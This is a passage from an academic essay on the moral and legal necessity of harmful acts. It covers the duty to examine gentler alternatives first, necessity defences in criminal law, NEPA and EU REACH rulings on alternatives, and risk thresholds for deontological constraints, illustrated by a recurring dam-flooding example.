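| Release water upstream without assessing it | 21.6 | 40 |
| Assess the release, then take the less harmful measure | 7.6 | 39 |

Opening the spillway immediately passes Lazar's necessity test when compared with doing nothing. The blind release is more harmful than opening the spillway, so it cannot make opening the spillway unnecessary. But opening the spillway immediately inflicts 2.4 more units of harm than assessing the release first and averts only 1 more, so it is unnecessary by Lazar's test. It would be necessary if assessing first meant averting 3 fewer units of harm instead of 1.

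Lazar doesn't discuss whether investigating counts as an alternative, but one of his examples suggests that it does. Three people each face an attacker. Acting alone, each can save himself only by killing, but together they could subdue all three attackers without killing anyone. Acting together isn't an option for any one of them because it depends on the others, but Lazar says each can ask the others to cooperate. If asking is an option for a defender, then commissioning a report is an option too.

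Suppose the report shows that the release would do harm of 30. Opening the spillway is now necessary, and the residents lose their homes just as they would have without the report. An engineer who skipped the assessment and later learned the release's true harm would be in the same position as the defender whose grenade hurt nobody. She would have chosen the best option by luck, even though her evidence favored checking first.

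### Knowing that a gentler option probably exists

Lazar argues in a footnote that killing an attacker in self-defence can be necessary even though we know in advance that there is almost always a non-lethal way to stop her. It can be necessary because the defender doesn't know how to stop her non-lethally in this case. The same reasoning answers somebody in the hamlet who argues that flooding it can't be necessary because there is almost certainly another way to save the town, even if nobody has found it.

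This seems right for someone who has to act immediately. Suppose that one of 10,000 codes would make the dam's control system lower the water harmlessly, and that the engineer has time to enter only one. She knows that a harmless option exists, but she can only guess which code it is, and a guess will almost certainly fail and leave the town to flood.

The answer is less convincing when the agent has time to find out how. It then depends on what counts as the agent's evidence, and Lazar deliberately leaves open what evidence is "available" and what makes an agent "reasonable". In the hidden button case, Lazar stipulates that the defender doesn't know about the button and couldn't be expected to. Suppose instead that the defender has never bothered to read a page of instructions on the desk. Or suppose he knows that the office has some such device, and the attacker phones to say she will arrive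 in an hour. When she bursts in, he may be just as ignorant as before and have just as little time, but now he could have been expected to know.

It seems more sensible to count evidence as available if the agent knows a way to get it, has the time, and would bear a burden that is small compared with the harm the evidence might prevent. This fits Lazar's verdicts, because the defender in the original case has no idea that there is a button to look for, and someone facing a gunman has no time to study anatomy. If only what the agent already has in mind counted as available, she could make a harm necessary by refusing to read anything. Counting everything that anybody could discover would make judging by her evidence no different from judging by the facts, and almost no killing would be necessary.

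Knowing that a gentler option probably exists is therefore mainly a reason to look for it. Whether to look depends on the chance of finding it, which can be much lower than the chance that it exists. Suppose the engineer is 90 per cent sure that some combination of gates would save the town and do harm of only 2. As before, each hour of delay adds two percentage points to the chance that the dam fails, with a loss of 100. An hour's search is worthwhile if the chance of finding such a plan is at least 23 per cent. If she can call in people who know the river and would find the plan half the time, assuming it exists, the chance is 45 per cent and she should wait. If she is just as sure that the plan exists but is alone and would find it only one time in twenty, the chance is 4.5 per cent and she should open the spillway.

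### The duty to look first

In *Information, Ignorance, and Obligations to Know*, Pongiglione (2021) gives an everyday example of a duty to look: a driver should make sure nobody is behind the car before reversing. Gideon Rosen calls such duties "procedural epistemic obligations". They require us to take steps to learn things that might affect whether we may act as we plan, and they come from our other obligations. The driver has to look because she must not run anyone over. If she reverses into a child without looking, she can't defend herself by saying she had no evidence of a child. Similarly, the engineer's duty to check the upstream release would come from her duty not to flood people's homes needlessly.

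Duties to gather information are hard to explain if what we ought to do depends on what we believe. Suppose the engineer's only duty to the hamlet is not to flood it while believing that she has a gentler option. She can comply by never checking whether she has one, because then she will never have that belief. Holly Smith (2014), in *The Subjective Moral Duty to Inform Oneself before Acting*, argues that belief-relative theories of duty cannot correctly determine when we ought to gather more information. Swenson (2016), in *Subjective Deontology and the Duty to Gather Information*, replies that they can, and develops principles for how much moral weight these theories should give to particular actions.

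Lee-Stronach (2020), in *The Problem of Ignorance*, defends these theories differently, using decision theory to measure the moral importance of information. For example, if the engineer gives destroyed homes extra weight, she ought to pay more for an assessment that might spare them, as in the earlier calculation. Her duty to investigate then depends on the same moral weights as her duty not to do harm, and she can't escape it by remaining ignorant.

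It is harder to say how much checking this requires. The *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy* (2020) calls a duty to question all our beliefs poor advice, and a duty to reflect "to some reasonable degree" too vague to help. Lazar's "reasonable agent" is vague in the same way. An agent with figures can make the standard more definite by working out when the benefits of checking outweigh its drawbacks. When checking is quick and easy, she may not need figures. If a telephone call would cost almost nothing and delay her by a minute, it is reasonable to make it unless she already knows that no answer would change what she does.

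The standard should also be stricter for the engineer than for someone under attack. Lazar gives considerable extra weight to harm to people who have done nothing to lose their protection against it. A small chance of sparing the hamlet can therefore justify more checking than the same chance of sparing a murderer.

Sometimes the agent doesn't look for alternatives until it is too late. If the engineer has a week's warning of the upstream release and ignores it until the last few minutes, opening the spillway may be the only way left to save the town. If so, it is now necessary, and she should do it. This fits with McMahan's view that proportionality is always about what an act will do from now on. But the residents can still complain about how she spent the week, and she can't answer them by saying that she had no choice at the end.

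Whether we should blame her depends partly on why she didn't check. According to the *Routledge Encyclopedia*, "volitionists" hold that people are to blame for their ignorance only if they were aware that they had to inform themselves better. "Attributionists" blame them whenever the ignorance comes from a lack of moral concern. An engineer who never thought about alternatives because she didn't care about the hamlet would be blameless to volitionists but not to attributionists. The volitionists' view seems too generous to her, since she would have thought of checking if she had cared about the residents.

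### Other people's options and knowledge

*Necessity and Other-Defence* argues that other people's options should count when judging whether a defensive harm is necessary, because the purpose of such harm is to prevent the threat and it shouldn't matter who prevents it. In one example, a careful driver loses control of his car in a freak accident, and a pedestrian can save himself only by blowing up the car with a grenade. A rescuer can and will stop the car with spikes, which would injure the driver without killing him. Killing the driver is necessary if only the pedestrian's own options count, but not if the rescuer's option counts too. If the pedestrian can't know that the rescuer will act, though, killing the driver is permissible on his evidence but impermissible on the facts.

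How much these two verdicts differ depends largely on whether people can talk to each other. If another operator controls the gates upstream and is willing to release the water safely, the engineer's evidence doesn't include his willingness until she phones him. Once he has told her, flooding the hamlet is unnecessary on either standard.

Organisations raise a similar problem. Lazar leaves open whether a group's evidence is what its best-informed member knows, what the average member knows, or everything its members collectively know. Suppose a junior colleague assessed the upstream release three years ago and filed a report showing it was safe. If the agency's evidence includes everything its staff know, the agency had already evaluated a less harmful option and flooded the hamlet anyway. If it includes only what the average employee knows, the agency could make more of its harmful acts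 count as necessary by circulating fewer reports.

### Indefinitely many alternatives

An agent who has examined every alternative she can think of may still have missed most of what she could do. McMahan's *Proportionate Defense* describes this problem for a state considering a war to protect people in another country. To judge whether the war would be proportionate, the state should apparently compare it with not going to war, but that could mean doing any of indefinitely many other things.

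Gregory Kavka proposed comparing a war with whatever the state would most probably do otherwise. McMahan objects that if the state would otherwise commit genocide, even a terrible war would count as proportionate. Thomas Hurka proposed comparing it with the least beneficial permissible alternative. If that were collecting debts from poor countries, the relief to those countries while the state was busy fighting would help to justify killing bystanders, which seems arbitrary. Using the best permissible alternative would turn proportionality into a requirement to do as much good as possible. McMahan instead leaves out what the state would otherwise have done and counts only the harm that the war would cause and prevent.

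This makes proportionality manageable, but necessity still requires a comparison with every other means to the same end. An agent can often assess many of them at once. Suppose draining the reservoir by any route except the spillway would take at least two hours, and the dam will fail in one hour. The engineer can rule out all the other routes, including any that nobody has thought of. She has assessed them as a group by a feature they share, rather than guessing that they might be worse.

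McMahan suggests treating the least harmful of the remaining options as the default and asking whether each of the others would be a proportionate way to avoid the default's harm. Any better option replaces the default. For example, if the upstream release turned out to do harm of 2, the engineer would have to justify doing harm of 10 to avoid harm of 2.

McMahan raises a powerful objection to his own method. Option A may be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C, because some considerations may matter only when we compare A with C directly. An agent who rejected C in favor of B, and then B in favor of A, would have made a mistake. This can't happen with fixed numbers like those in Lazar's pairs, because each option has a single score, the harm it averts minus the harm it inflicts. But if moral weights change with the comparison, the engineer has to compare each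 new option with the ones she has already rejected.

Underwood (2019), in *Moral Reasoning and Action in War*, thinks that whether an act is necessary depends on more than the harm it inflicts and the harm it averts. In one of his cases, one hooligan is about to paralyse a victim and another is about to break the victim's ankles. A defender can stop both attacks by breaking either the first man's legs or the second man's ankles. Breaking the ankles does less harm, but Underwood thinks the defender should break the first man's legs, because someone who threatens paralysis is liable to much worse. He therefore prefers McMahan's broader test, on which the necessary option is the one with the morally best trade-off. When soldiers are uncertain, he recommends maximising the expectation that the people most responsible for a threat bear the resulting harm. This is little help to the engineer, because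 nobody in the town or the hamlet is responsible for the flood.

Underwood contrasts his proposal with Lazar's later work, which derives what an agent may do directly from her evidence about the moral reasons. Lazar argues that doing the objectively right thing when the facts are in doubt takes luck, and that a theory should instead describe what a morally skilled agent would choose. On that approach, part of the skill is plausibly recognising when one has too little evidence to act. Smith similarly says that we often can and should defer a moral decision until we have better information.

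The list of alternatives becomes even longer if we describe the end more broadly. Oberman, in *Killing and Rescuing*, argues that killing someone to save others can be unnecessary because the rescuer could save different people from a different threat. He thinks this has radical implications, since there are many ways to save people peacefully from poverty and disease. *Necessity and Other-Defence* rejects this view. It argues that saving one victim by killing a villain and saving a different victim by breaking another villain's finger are separate ends, and the necessity condition doesn't determine which to pursue.

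McMahan also keeps such choices out of the necessity condition but thinks they can still make an act wrong. His example is a state that could save 10,000 people by going to war or 100,000 by eradicating a disease, but cannot afford both. The war might be necessary and proportionate, and the state might still have to fight the disease instead. It seems better to treat the objection separately, as McMahan does, than to make it part of necessity, because on Oberman's view the engineer would have to compare flooding the hamlet with every other rescue she could carry out instead of saving the town, and she will never have examined most of them.

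### Stopping the search early

An agent who wants to do the harmful thing has a reason to stop looking for alternatives. *The Third Alternative* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2007) illustrates this with the argument that adults should encourage children to believe in Santa Claus because it gives them a sense of wonder and makes them behave. Even if encouraging the belief is better than doing nothing, there may be better ways to get those benefits, such as taking children to watch a rocket launch. Yudkowsky thinks people often defend a questionable policy by comparing it only with doing nothing. They don't want to find a better alternative, because it would destroy their justification.

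He describes a bias in when people stop looking for a better policy. If the first policy they find helps others but is inconvenient for them, they keep looking for one that would help more. If it is convenient, they stop immediately and say they have no time. He suggests asking yourself whether you would be glad to find something better, then spending five timed minutes trying to think of it, while watching for a tendency to think of only bad ideas. In *Motivated Stopping and Motivated Continuation*, he concedes that evidence is often costly and slow to gather, so stopping is sometimes right, but warns that the decision to stop can be as biased as the search.

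The Santa Claus essay gives no data on how common this is. But if it happens at all, it affects how much we should trust someone who says she looked and found nothing. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a gentler option exists. If a serious search would find it 80 per cent of the time, finding nothing lowers that chance to 17 per cent. If a half-hearted search would find it only 10 per cent of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance only to 47 per cent. An agency that had long wanted the hamlet's land could truthfully report that it had looked for alternatives and found none, but the report would be almost no evidence that none existed. A search by someone who wants to find an alternative, such as one of the residents, would be much better evidence.

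Whether the flooding is necessary depends on what a reasonable agent would judge on the evidence, so a bad motive doesn't by itself make it unnecessary. But a bad motive is a good reason to ask how long the search lasted and who carried it out. Yudkowsky's minimum of five minutes is not demanding, even in an emergency. At the rate the danger is growing in the dam case, five minutes of thought is worth the delay if it has a 2 per cent chance of producing a plan that does harm of 2 instead of 10.

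## Laws that require alternatives to be examined first

A court can't just accept someone's claim that she had no other choice, so it needs rules about who has the burden of proof and what happens if nobody can tell whether a better option existed. Criminal courts apply such rules after an emergency is over, while regulators apply them to planned harms, when there is still time to look for a better option.

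### The defence of necessity

In July 1884, Thomas Dudley and Edwin Stephens were adrift in an open boat with another man and a boy, Richard Parker, after losing their yacht in a storm. Dudley and Stephens killed Parker for food. The jury's findings, which appear in Michigan State University's *Dudley Stephens excerpts*, describe something very close to a stark dilemma. The jury found "no appreciable chance of saving life" except by killing someone for the others to eat. It also found that the men would probably have died otherwise, and that Parker, who was weaker, would probably have died before them. The jury left the judges to decide whether the killing was murder.

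In *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens*, Lord Coleridge and four other judges of the England and Wales High Court held that killing an innocent person to save oneself is murder. They found no authority for a private right to do so. The seventeenth-century judge Matthew Hale had written that a man who can escape death only by killing an innocent person "ought rather to die himself". On this view, even proof that they had no alternative would not have helped Dudley and Stephens.

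Coleridge also doubted that the killing was necessary. He said a passing ship might have picked the men up the next day, or might never have come, and the killing would have been pointless in either case. This overlooks a third possibility, that the men would survive until a ship came only if they ate the boy. The jury thought this was probably what had happened.

His better argument was to ask, "Who is to be the judge of this sort of necessity?" He feared that the person who stood to gain from a killing would decide whether it was necessary. That is a good reason not to rely on the killer's own judgement, but a weaker reason to reject the defence altogether, since a court can check that judgement, as the jury had just done.

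Canadian law allows the defence within narrow limits. In the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Perka, Nelson, Hines and Johnson* (1984), a ship smuggling marijuana from Colombia to Alaska developed mechanical trouble in bad weather and ran aground on the Canadian coast. The captain feared it would capsize and ordered the crew to unload the cargo. Prosecutors charged the smugglers with importing drugs into Canada, and the smugglers replied that they had never meant to bring the drugs there.

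The jury acquitted the smugglers, but the trial judge had instructed it poorly. Quimbee's *Perka v. The Queen* explains that he first told the jurors that the emergency had to make it impossible to obey the law. He later told them it was enough if a reasonable person would have been justified in bringing the boat to shore, and didn't mention whether the smugglers could have dealt with the danger lawfully. The Supreme Court upheld an order for a new trial.

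The defence of necessity requires that the accused faced a clear and imminent danger, had no reasonable legal alternative, and did no more harm than he was trying to avoid. Justice Dickson, who wrote for the majority, treated necessity as an excuse rather than a justification. The act is still wrong, but the law doesn't punish someone who had no realistic choice. The excuse is therefore unavailable to someone who had a reasonable legal alternative.

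Alexi's *The common law defence of necessity* gives escaping and asking the police for protection as examples of lawful alternatives. An alternative can be reasonable even if it is painful and only partly solves the problem. In *R. v. Latimer* (2001), a father had killed his severely disabled daughter to end her suffering. The Supreme Court held that he had a lawful alternative: he could have struggled on, reducing her pain as far as possible, or let an institution care for her. But the court also said that the accused need not have reached the last resort imaginable. It considers what the accused believed on reasonable grounds, so an escape route he couldn't have known about doesn't count against him. This is close to Lazar's moral test, which also relies on a reasonable person's view of the evidence.

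Dickson doubted that the excuse would cover someone who should have foreseen that his own conduct would create the emergency. An engineer who ignored the upstream release for a week might therefore have no defence for illegally opening the spillway at the last minute, even if opening it was the right decision by then.

The accused must produce some evidence of necessity. The prosecution must then disprove the defence beyond a reasonable doubt, according to a list of rules from the Courts of Nova Scotia. If the jurors can't decide whether there was a reasonable lawful alternative, they must acquit.

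### The American duty to study alternatives

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970, or NEPA, requires a federal agency to publish an environmental impact statement before it takes a major action that would significantly affect the environment, such as approving a mine. The statement describes the action's likely effects and compares the action with alternatives, including doing nothing.

NEPA doesn't require an agency to choose the least harmful alternative. The Supreme Court has called the Act "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock", in an opinion quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2025). If a federal agency ran the engineer's dam, it could study the upstream release, find that it would do very little harm, and still flood the hamlet without violating NEPA. Some other American laws are stricter. Since 1966, for example, the Department of Transportation has been allowed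 to approve a road through a public park only if there is no "feasible and prudent" alternative.

No agency can study every alternative. In *Vermont Yankee* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that a study isn't inadequate just because it leaves out some alternative that a human mind could conceive of. The Court also expected critics to bring their alternatives to the agency's attention in time. *Forty Questions*, which the White House's Council on Environmental Quality issued in 1981, told agencies to cover alternatives that were practical or feasible using common sense, whether or not the company applying for a permit liked them. The law is fairly forgiving when an agency doesn't consider an option, but much less so when the agency knows of a good option and doesn't evaluate it.

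The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, made this a strict rule in *Citizens for a Better Henderson v. Hodel* (1985), holding that a viable but unexamined alternative makes an impact statement inadequate. A challenger had to show only that the alternative was feasible, served the project's purpose and differed significantly from those the agency had studied, not that it was better than the agency's plan.

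An agency can shorten the list by describing its purpose narrowly. If the engineer's purpose is "to protect the town", the upstream release is an alternative, but if it is "to lower the reservoir through the spillway", there are no alternatives. The Ninth Circuit (2025) approved a Forest Service study that compared only the agency's plan with doing nothing. The agency had included safety as a priority in the project's purpose, and the judges thought this reasonable even if it left fewer alternatives. They repeated that two options are enough as long as the agency "did not fail to consider a reasonable alternative", so a form of the old rule still applies.

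Congress narrowed the duty in 2023. The original Act required agencies to discuss "alternatives to the proposed action". The amended text requires "a reasonable range" of alternatives that meet the purpose of the proposal and, as Bloomberg Law's *Deference Is King, Downstream Effects Are Dead Post-Seven County* (2025) notes, are technically and economically feasible. Agencies must also analyse any environmental damage from not going ahead. They normally have two years and 150 pages for an impact statement.

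The Supreme Court's decision in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) then made studies harder to challenge. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of north-eastern Utah. An appeal court overturned the approval because the board hadn't analysed in detail the extra drilling and refining that would follow. The Supreme Court reversed the appeal court's ruling by eight votes to none, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*.

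The dispute was about the railway's effects, not alternatives to it, but the court's reasoning covers both. O'Connor, Schneider and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Year After Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* that judges must now defer to a study that is reasonable and reasonably explained. They must not "micromanage" the agency's decisions about how much detail to include or which alternatives to analyse. In 2025 the government also withdrew the council's regulations, which had required agencies to examine all reasonable alternatives. It confirmed the withdrawal with a final rule in January 2026.

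A flawed study no longer automatically cancels the project. WilmerHale's *One Year After Seven County* (2026) describes the central question as whether the agency had enough information to make an informed decision. As with the engineer's assessments, the missing analysis matters only if it could have changed the decision. But the agency is now judging a question it never studied, and once construction has begun, it has a strong motive to say the answer wouldn't have mattered.

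WilmerHale reviewed 44 decisions that applied *Seven County* and found that agencies won more than 80 per cent. In one, according to O'Connor and colleagues, the judges admitted that an agency's analysis of the option of doing nothing could perhaps have been clearer, but accepted it. In *Friends of Animals v. Burgum* (2026), the Ninth Circuit upheld a study of alternatives to a corral for 4,000 wild horses and burros. It would overturn an agency's decision only if the agency acted arbitrarily, for example by entirely failing to consider an important part of the problem.

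Agencies still lose in court if they manipulate the list of alternatives or contradict themselves. WilmerHale describes an Alaskan case in which the Forest Service built its growth forecasts into the purpose of a project, which ruled out every reasonable alternative. The Bureau of Land Management lost part of a case about the Willow oil project, also in Alaska. Mondaq's *Failure to Explain Selection of Project Alternative Violated NEPA and APA* explains that the bureau had considered only alternatives that would leave no economically viable amount of oil in the ground, then approved a smaller version of the project without explaining whether it met that standard. The court let the approval stand while the bureau corrected the error.

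### The European test for dangerous chemicals

The European Union's chemicals law, REACH, sets a date after which nobody may sell or use the most dangerous substances without an authorisation. If a company can't show that it has the risk under adequate control, it can get an authorisation only if the benefits of using the substance outweigh the risk and there is no suitable alternative.

The European Commission's *Assessment of Alternatives* (2020) sets out the courts' criteria for what counts as an alternative. An alternative must be safer and technically and economically feasible in the EU, and manufacturers must be able to supply enough of it. Something that works only in a laboratory doesn't count. If an alternative is suitable in general but not feasible for the applicant, the applicant may still get an authorisation, provided it submits a plan and timetable for switching.

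The leading case concerned two lead chromate pigments, one yellow and one red, that can cause cancer and damage fertility or unborn children. Manufacturers used them in paint for bridges, machinery and road markings because their colour was bright and durable. In November 2013, DCC Maastricht applied for permission to keep selling them for six uses.

Other paint makers told the regulators that they already sold substitutes, and one member state had banned lead chromates from road markings twenty years earlier. An expert committee nevertheless concluded that there were no suitable alternatives. In September 2016, with 23 member states in favour and three against, the European Commission authorised all six uses. To address the remaining doubt, it allowed customers to use the pigments only where nothing else would perform well enough, and gave them until June 2017 to report on the alternatives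 and prove that they needed the pigments.

Sweden challenged the authorisation, and the EU's General Court annulled it in March 2019 (case T-837/16). The Commission appealed, arguing that the General Court had demanded the impossible. It said that any scientific assessment is uncertain because new information can always overturn it.

The European Court of Justice rejected this argument in *Commission v Sweden* (2021) (case C-389/19 P). The court held that the applicant must show that no suitable alternative is available, and that the Commission must verify this for itself. If the applicant hasn't proved it, the Commission must refuse the authorisation. The proof doesn't have to be absolutely certain, and the Commission may grant an authorisation when the remaining doubts are negligible, but only after a detailed examination based on enough reliable information.

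The two conditions could not make up for the missing examination. Telling customers to use the pigments only where necessary repeated the general rule and added no real limit. It also left each customer to decide whether an alternative existed, which was Coleridge's worry about the men in the boat. The reporting condition was worse for the Commission, because it showed that the Commission was still collecting evidence on a question it should already have settled. The court held that the Commission cannot authorise such a substance first and check for alternatives later.

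The Commission conceded that alternatives were on the market, but it also argued that none performed quite as well and that it had chosen to accept no loss of performance. The court replied that this would make the authorisation unlawful anyway. The law exists to get dangerous substances replaced, and hardly anything would qualify as a replacement if it had to match the original in every respect. Requiring zero loss of performance rules out alternatives in much the same way as an American agency's narrow statement of purpose.

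Sweden's win nearly loosened the restrictions on the pigments. The General Court had assumed that annulling the authorisation would stop sales, but a company that applies in time may continue to sell its product until the Commission decides. The annulment alone would therefore have let DCC Maastricht sell the pigments for all six uses again, without the yearly limits of 2,100 tonnes of yellow and 900 tonnes of red. To prevent this, the Court of Justice kept the terms of the unlawful authorisation in force until the Commission made a new decision.

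That decision came in March 2022, after the permission for road markings and for professional painting of metal surfaces had expired. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 17.3.2022 refusing an authorisation* (2022) turned down the other four uses. The Commission still hadn't established that a suitable alternative existed, but it refused because the company's data couldn't resolve "major uncertainties". In 2016 the same kind of doubt had led to an authorisation with conditions.

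The Court of Justice later applied the same approach to chromium trioxide, which manufacturers use to plate metal. According to the European Commission's *European Court of Justice Judgment in Case C-144/21* (2025), applicants must now describe each use precisely enough for a meaningful comparison with alternatives. A single application for "various items" could cover many products that already have a substitute. The Commission found twelve other pending applications incomplete for similar reasons. In April 2026, however, the European Commission (2026) allowed a French company to use chromium trioxide in preparing small plastic parts for cosmetics packaging, with a review period ending in July 2030.

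### Who loses when doubt remains

| | Necessity defence in Canada | NEPA | REACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must prove what | Once the accused has produced some evidence, the prosecution must disprove necessity | A challenger must show that the agency's study was unreasonable | The applicant must show that there is no suitable alternative |
| Depth of study required | None in advance, but the accused must have had reasonable grounds for seeing no lawful way out | A reasonable range of feasible alternatives | Enough to leave only negligible doubt |
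| If doubt remains | The jury must acquit | The agency may go ahead if it has explained itself reasonably | The Commission must refuse |
| During the study | The act has already happened | The project waits | Existing use usually continues |

The criminal rule and the REACH rule treat doubt in opposite ways, which makes sense if they are guarding against different mistakes. Suppose there is a probability p that a suitable alternative exists. If one does, allowing the harmful act causes avoidable harm H. If none does, forbidding the act loses a net benefit B. Forbidding it is better on average when

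pH > (1 − p)B, or p > B/(B + H)

If a "negligible" doubt means a probability of at most 5 per cent, then under REACH the avoidable harm in effect counts as 19 times as bad as the lost benefit. The ratio is reversed in a criminal trial, where, if proof beyond a reasonable doubt means being 95 per cent sure, punishing someone who had no alternative counts as 19 times as bad as acquitting someone who had one. NEPA doesn't fit the formula, because an agency that has done its study may choose the more harmful option even when there is no doubt.

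REACH's rule is good when people are reasonably safe if the regulator refuses. Without lead chromate, for example, some paint may fade sooner. But in the dam case, suppose a similar rule stopped the engineer from opening the spillway until she had ruled out the upstream release, and the assessment was inconclusive. She would have to do nothing, and the expected loss would rise from 10 to 40.

The burden of proof also affects how much anyone learns about alternatives. A company that needs an authorisation has a reason to pay for research into them, and it knows its own products better than a regulator does. If the public had to prove that an alternative existed, the company would benefit from knowing as little as possible. But a company researching alternatives to its own product would prefer to find none. REACH partly corrects for this by inviting rival manufacturers to submit evidence, as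 they did in the lead chromate case.

### Delay as a harm

Critics of these duties say that studying alternatives takes so long that the delay does more damage than the study prevents. Justice Kavanaugh, who wrote the *Seven County* opinion, compared NEPA to an acorn that had grown into "a judicial oak", according to The New York Times' *Supreme Court Curbs Scope of Environmental Reviews* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Kavanaugh Urges NEPA Course Correction. Courts Should Listen* gives the example of an Alaskan gold mine that opened 17 years late. Lawyers who have represented the mining industry wrote the article, and it doesn't separate the time spent studying alternatives from the time spent on everything else, including lawsuits. But delay can be harmful, especially when the project is something like a flood barrier.

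The Washington Legal Foundation (2025) complains that challengers could always point to one more alternative that an agency hadn't examined. This is a fair criticism of the Ninth Circuit's old rule if courts apply it strictly. An agency could study twenty options, stop at a sensible point, and still lose because it hadn't examined a viable twenty-first, whether or not examining it was worth the time.

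These are reasons to limit the duty, and the law can do so without abandoning it. An agency can count delay among the harms it compares. The 2023 amendments encourage this by requiring agencies to analyse the damage from doing nothing. Congress can also set deadlines, although a fixed two-year limit is far too long for a failing dam and may be too short for a nuclear waste site.

The harm from a delay also depends on what people may do in the meantime. A project must wait for its NEPA review, so the applicant wants the study finished quickly, whereas the harmful use usually continues during a REACH review, so the applicant can gain from a slow decision. In the lead chromate case, the company applied in 2013 and could still legally sell the pigments for some uses until 2022. After the chromium trioxide judgment, the old authorisation lapsed in April 2024, and companies could keep using the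 substance without having to meet the authorisation's safety conditions.

The European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, found in her *Decision on the risk management of dangerous chemical substances* that the Commission took 14.5 months on average to draft a decision, when the law allows three. She suspected that some companies might be submitting incomplete applications to gain time. She wanted the Commission to enforce the burden of proof sooner by promptly refusing applications that don't contain enough evidence about alternatives, so that companies can't keep using a substance while everyone waits for better evidence.

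The Commission denied that it had been too lenient and blamed the number of applications, disagreements among member states and the work of applying the new judgments. It also said that companies would probably sue if it refused more applications, because its expert committees had supported almost all of them so far. It now adds substances to the authorisation list more cautiously and thinks that direct restrictions may be less of a burden, because they don't require companies to submit applications.

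## How much risk of harm a moral constraint allows

The engineer knows that opening the spillway will destroy the hamlet. With many other acts, such as driving to work, people know only that they might hurt somebody. Such risks are no special problem for an agent who minimises expected harm. They are harder for someone who accepts a moral constraint, a rule against a type of act, such as killing an innocent person, that holds even when breaking it would prevent more such acts. They are hardest for absolutists, who think no benefit could justify breaking the rule.

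### Every risk, or only certain harm

An absolutist could forbid any act that has some chance of breaking a moral constraint, or only acts that are certain to break it. Huemer (2010) argues in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that neither position is acceptable.

A moral constraint that forbids every risk of harm would forbid nearly everything. Any car journey might kill a pedestrian, and almost anything you do might break a promise you have forgotten making. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, quotes Shelly Kagan's remark that we would have to "stay huddled in the corner, not daring to move". A constraint that forbids only actions certain to cause harm would never apply to anything, because even someone who fires a gun at a stranger's head cannot be quite certain that it won't jam.

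Some absolutists try to keep the ban on every risk by applying it only to intentional harm. A driver can't be sure that she won't kill anyone, but she can be fairly sure that she isn't trying to. Huemer replies that people often harm someone intentionally without knowing whether that person is innocent, as a court does when it punishes a defendant. A court that had to be certain of guilt could never punish anyone, but one that had to refrain only when it was certain of innocence could punish almost anyone.

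### Setting a limit

The natural compromise is a threshold rule, which forbids an act if its chance of breaking the constraint is above some limit, such as 10 per cent. Below the limit, the act's benefits may justify it. Critics object that any particular limit is arbitrary.

Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, derives a limit instead of picking one. Suppose you have tickets to a game this afternoon but vaguely remember promising to help a friend paint her house, and you can't reach her to ask. Suppose also that keeping a promise is better than any amount of fun, and breaking one is worse than any amount of boredom. If the chance that you promised is at least 50 per cent, painting is at least as likely as the game to achieve a result of any given quality or better, and for some levels of quality it is more likely. It is then hard to see what reason you could have for choosing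 the game. If the chance is 49 per cent, the argument fails, because the game is more likely than painting to turn out at least as well as an afternoon of harmless fun.

The limit of one half therefore follows from a principle almost everybody accepts. Tarsney concedes that this limit looks far too lax for a judge who may be punishing an innocent person, and offers it as the least a constraint could require. The limit also depends on the alternatives. If there is a one in three chance that your team will lose and you will have a worse time than you would have had painting, the limit drops to 40 per cent.

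### The two skiers

The best-known objection to threshold rules comes from Jackson and Smith, in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*. In their example, two skiers are heading down a mountain on different paths, and each is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. You can save each group only by shooting the skier responsible. You believe you may kill a skier who is doing this on purpose but must never kill one who doesn't know of the danger.

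Suppose that each skier has a 6 per cent chance of being innocent, independently of the other, and that your limit is 10 per cent. You may shoot the first skier, and you may shoot the second. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is

1 − 0.94² = 0.116

so shooting both carries a risk of 11.6 per cent, which is over the limit. It seems that you may fire each shot but may not fire both.

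You could reply that the limit applies to each shot separately. But if you can hit both skiers with one bullet, that single shot has a risk of 11.6 per cent, and it would be strange if you were allowed to kill them with two bullets but not with one. Tarsney answers that you are still making two choices, whether to kill each skier, and carrying them out with one movement. This works as long as you could have shot them separately. If your only options are to shoot both or neither, you have one choice, and on Tarsney's view you must let all twenty people die, which he admits is very counterintuitive.

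Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith*, defend a limit on the risk of wronging each person, instead of a limit for each act. The risk of wronging each skier is 6 per cent, however many bullets you use, so you may shoot both.

This reply fits the idea that constraints protect individuals, but it has two weaknesses. The original problem comes back if both risks fall on the same person, since two acts that each have a 6 per cent chance of wronging her are again over the limit together. Huemer also shows that a limit per person can favour spreading a terrible risk over a crowd. He imagines a soldier who can end a just war, and save many more lives than he takes, in any of three ways:

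| Tactic | Chance of killing innocent people | Greatest risk to any one innocent person |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot the enemy leader's brother, who may be a civilian | 10.1% chance of killing one | 10.1% |
| Bomb a building whose 500 occupants may all be civilians | 10% chance of killing 500 | 10% |
| Destroy one of ten cities, chosen at random, with a million civilians in each | Certain to kill a million | 10% |

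If the limit is a 10 per cent risk of harm per person, the soldier may not shoot the brother but may destroy a city. Changing the limit doesn't help, because one can always adjust the number of cities in the example to match.

### A thousand small risks

Most people run small risks over and over. If an act has a 0.1 per cent chance of killing somebody, and people perform it 1,000 times independently, the chance of at least one death is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Fried makes this point when she writes that delivering groceries will eventually hurt someone.

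An absolutist could apply the limit to everything an agent does in her life. With a limit of 10 per cent, she could perform such an act 105 times and would then have to stop. Huemer objects that people would end up with different duties for no good reason. A juror who had once helped to convict someone with a 4 per cent chance of being innocent might need stronger evidence to convict than another juror on the same case.

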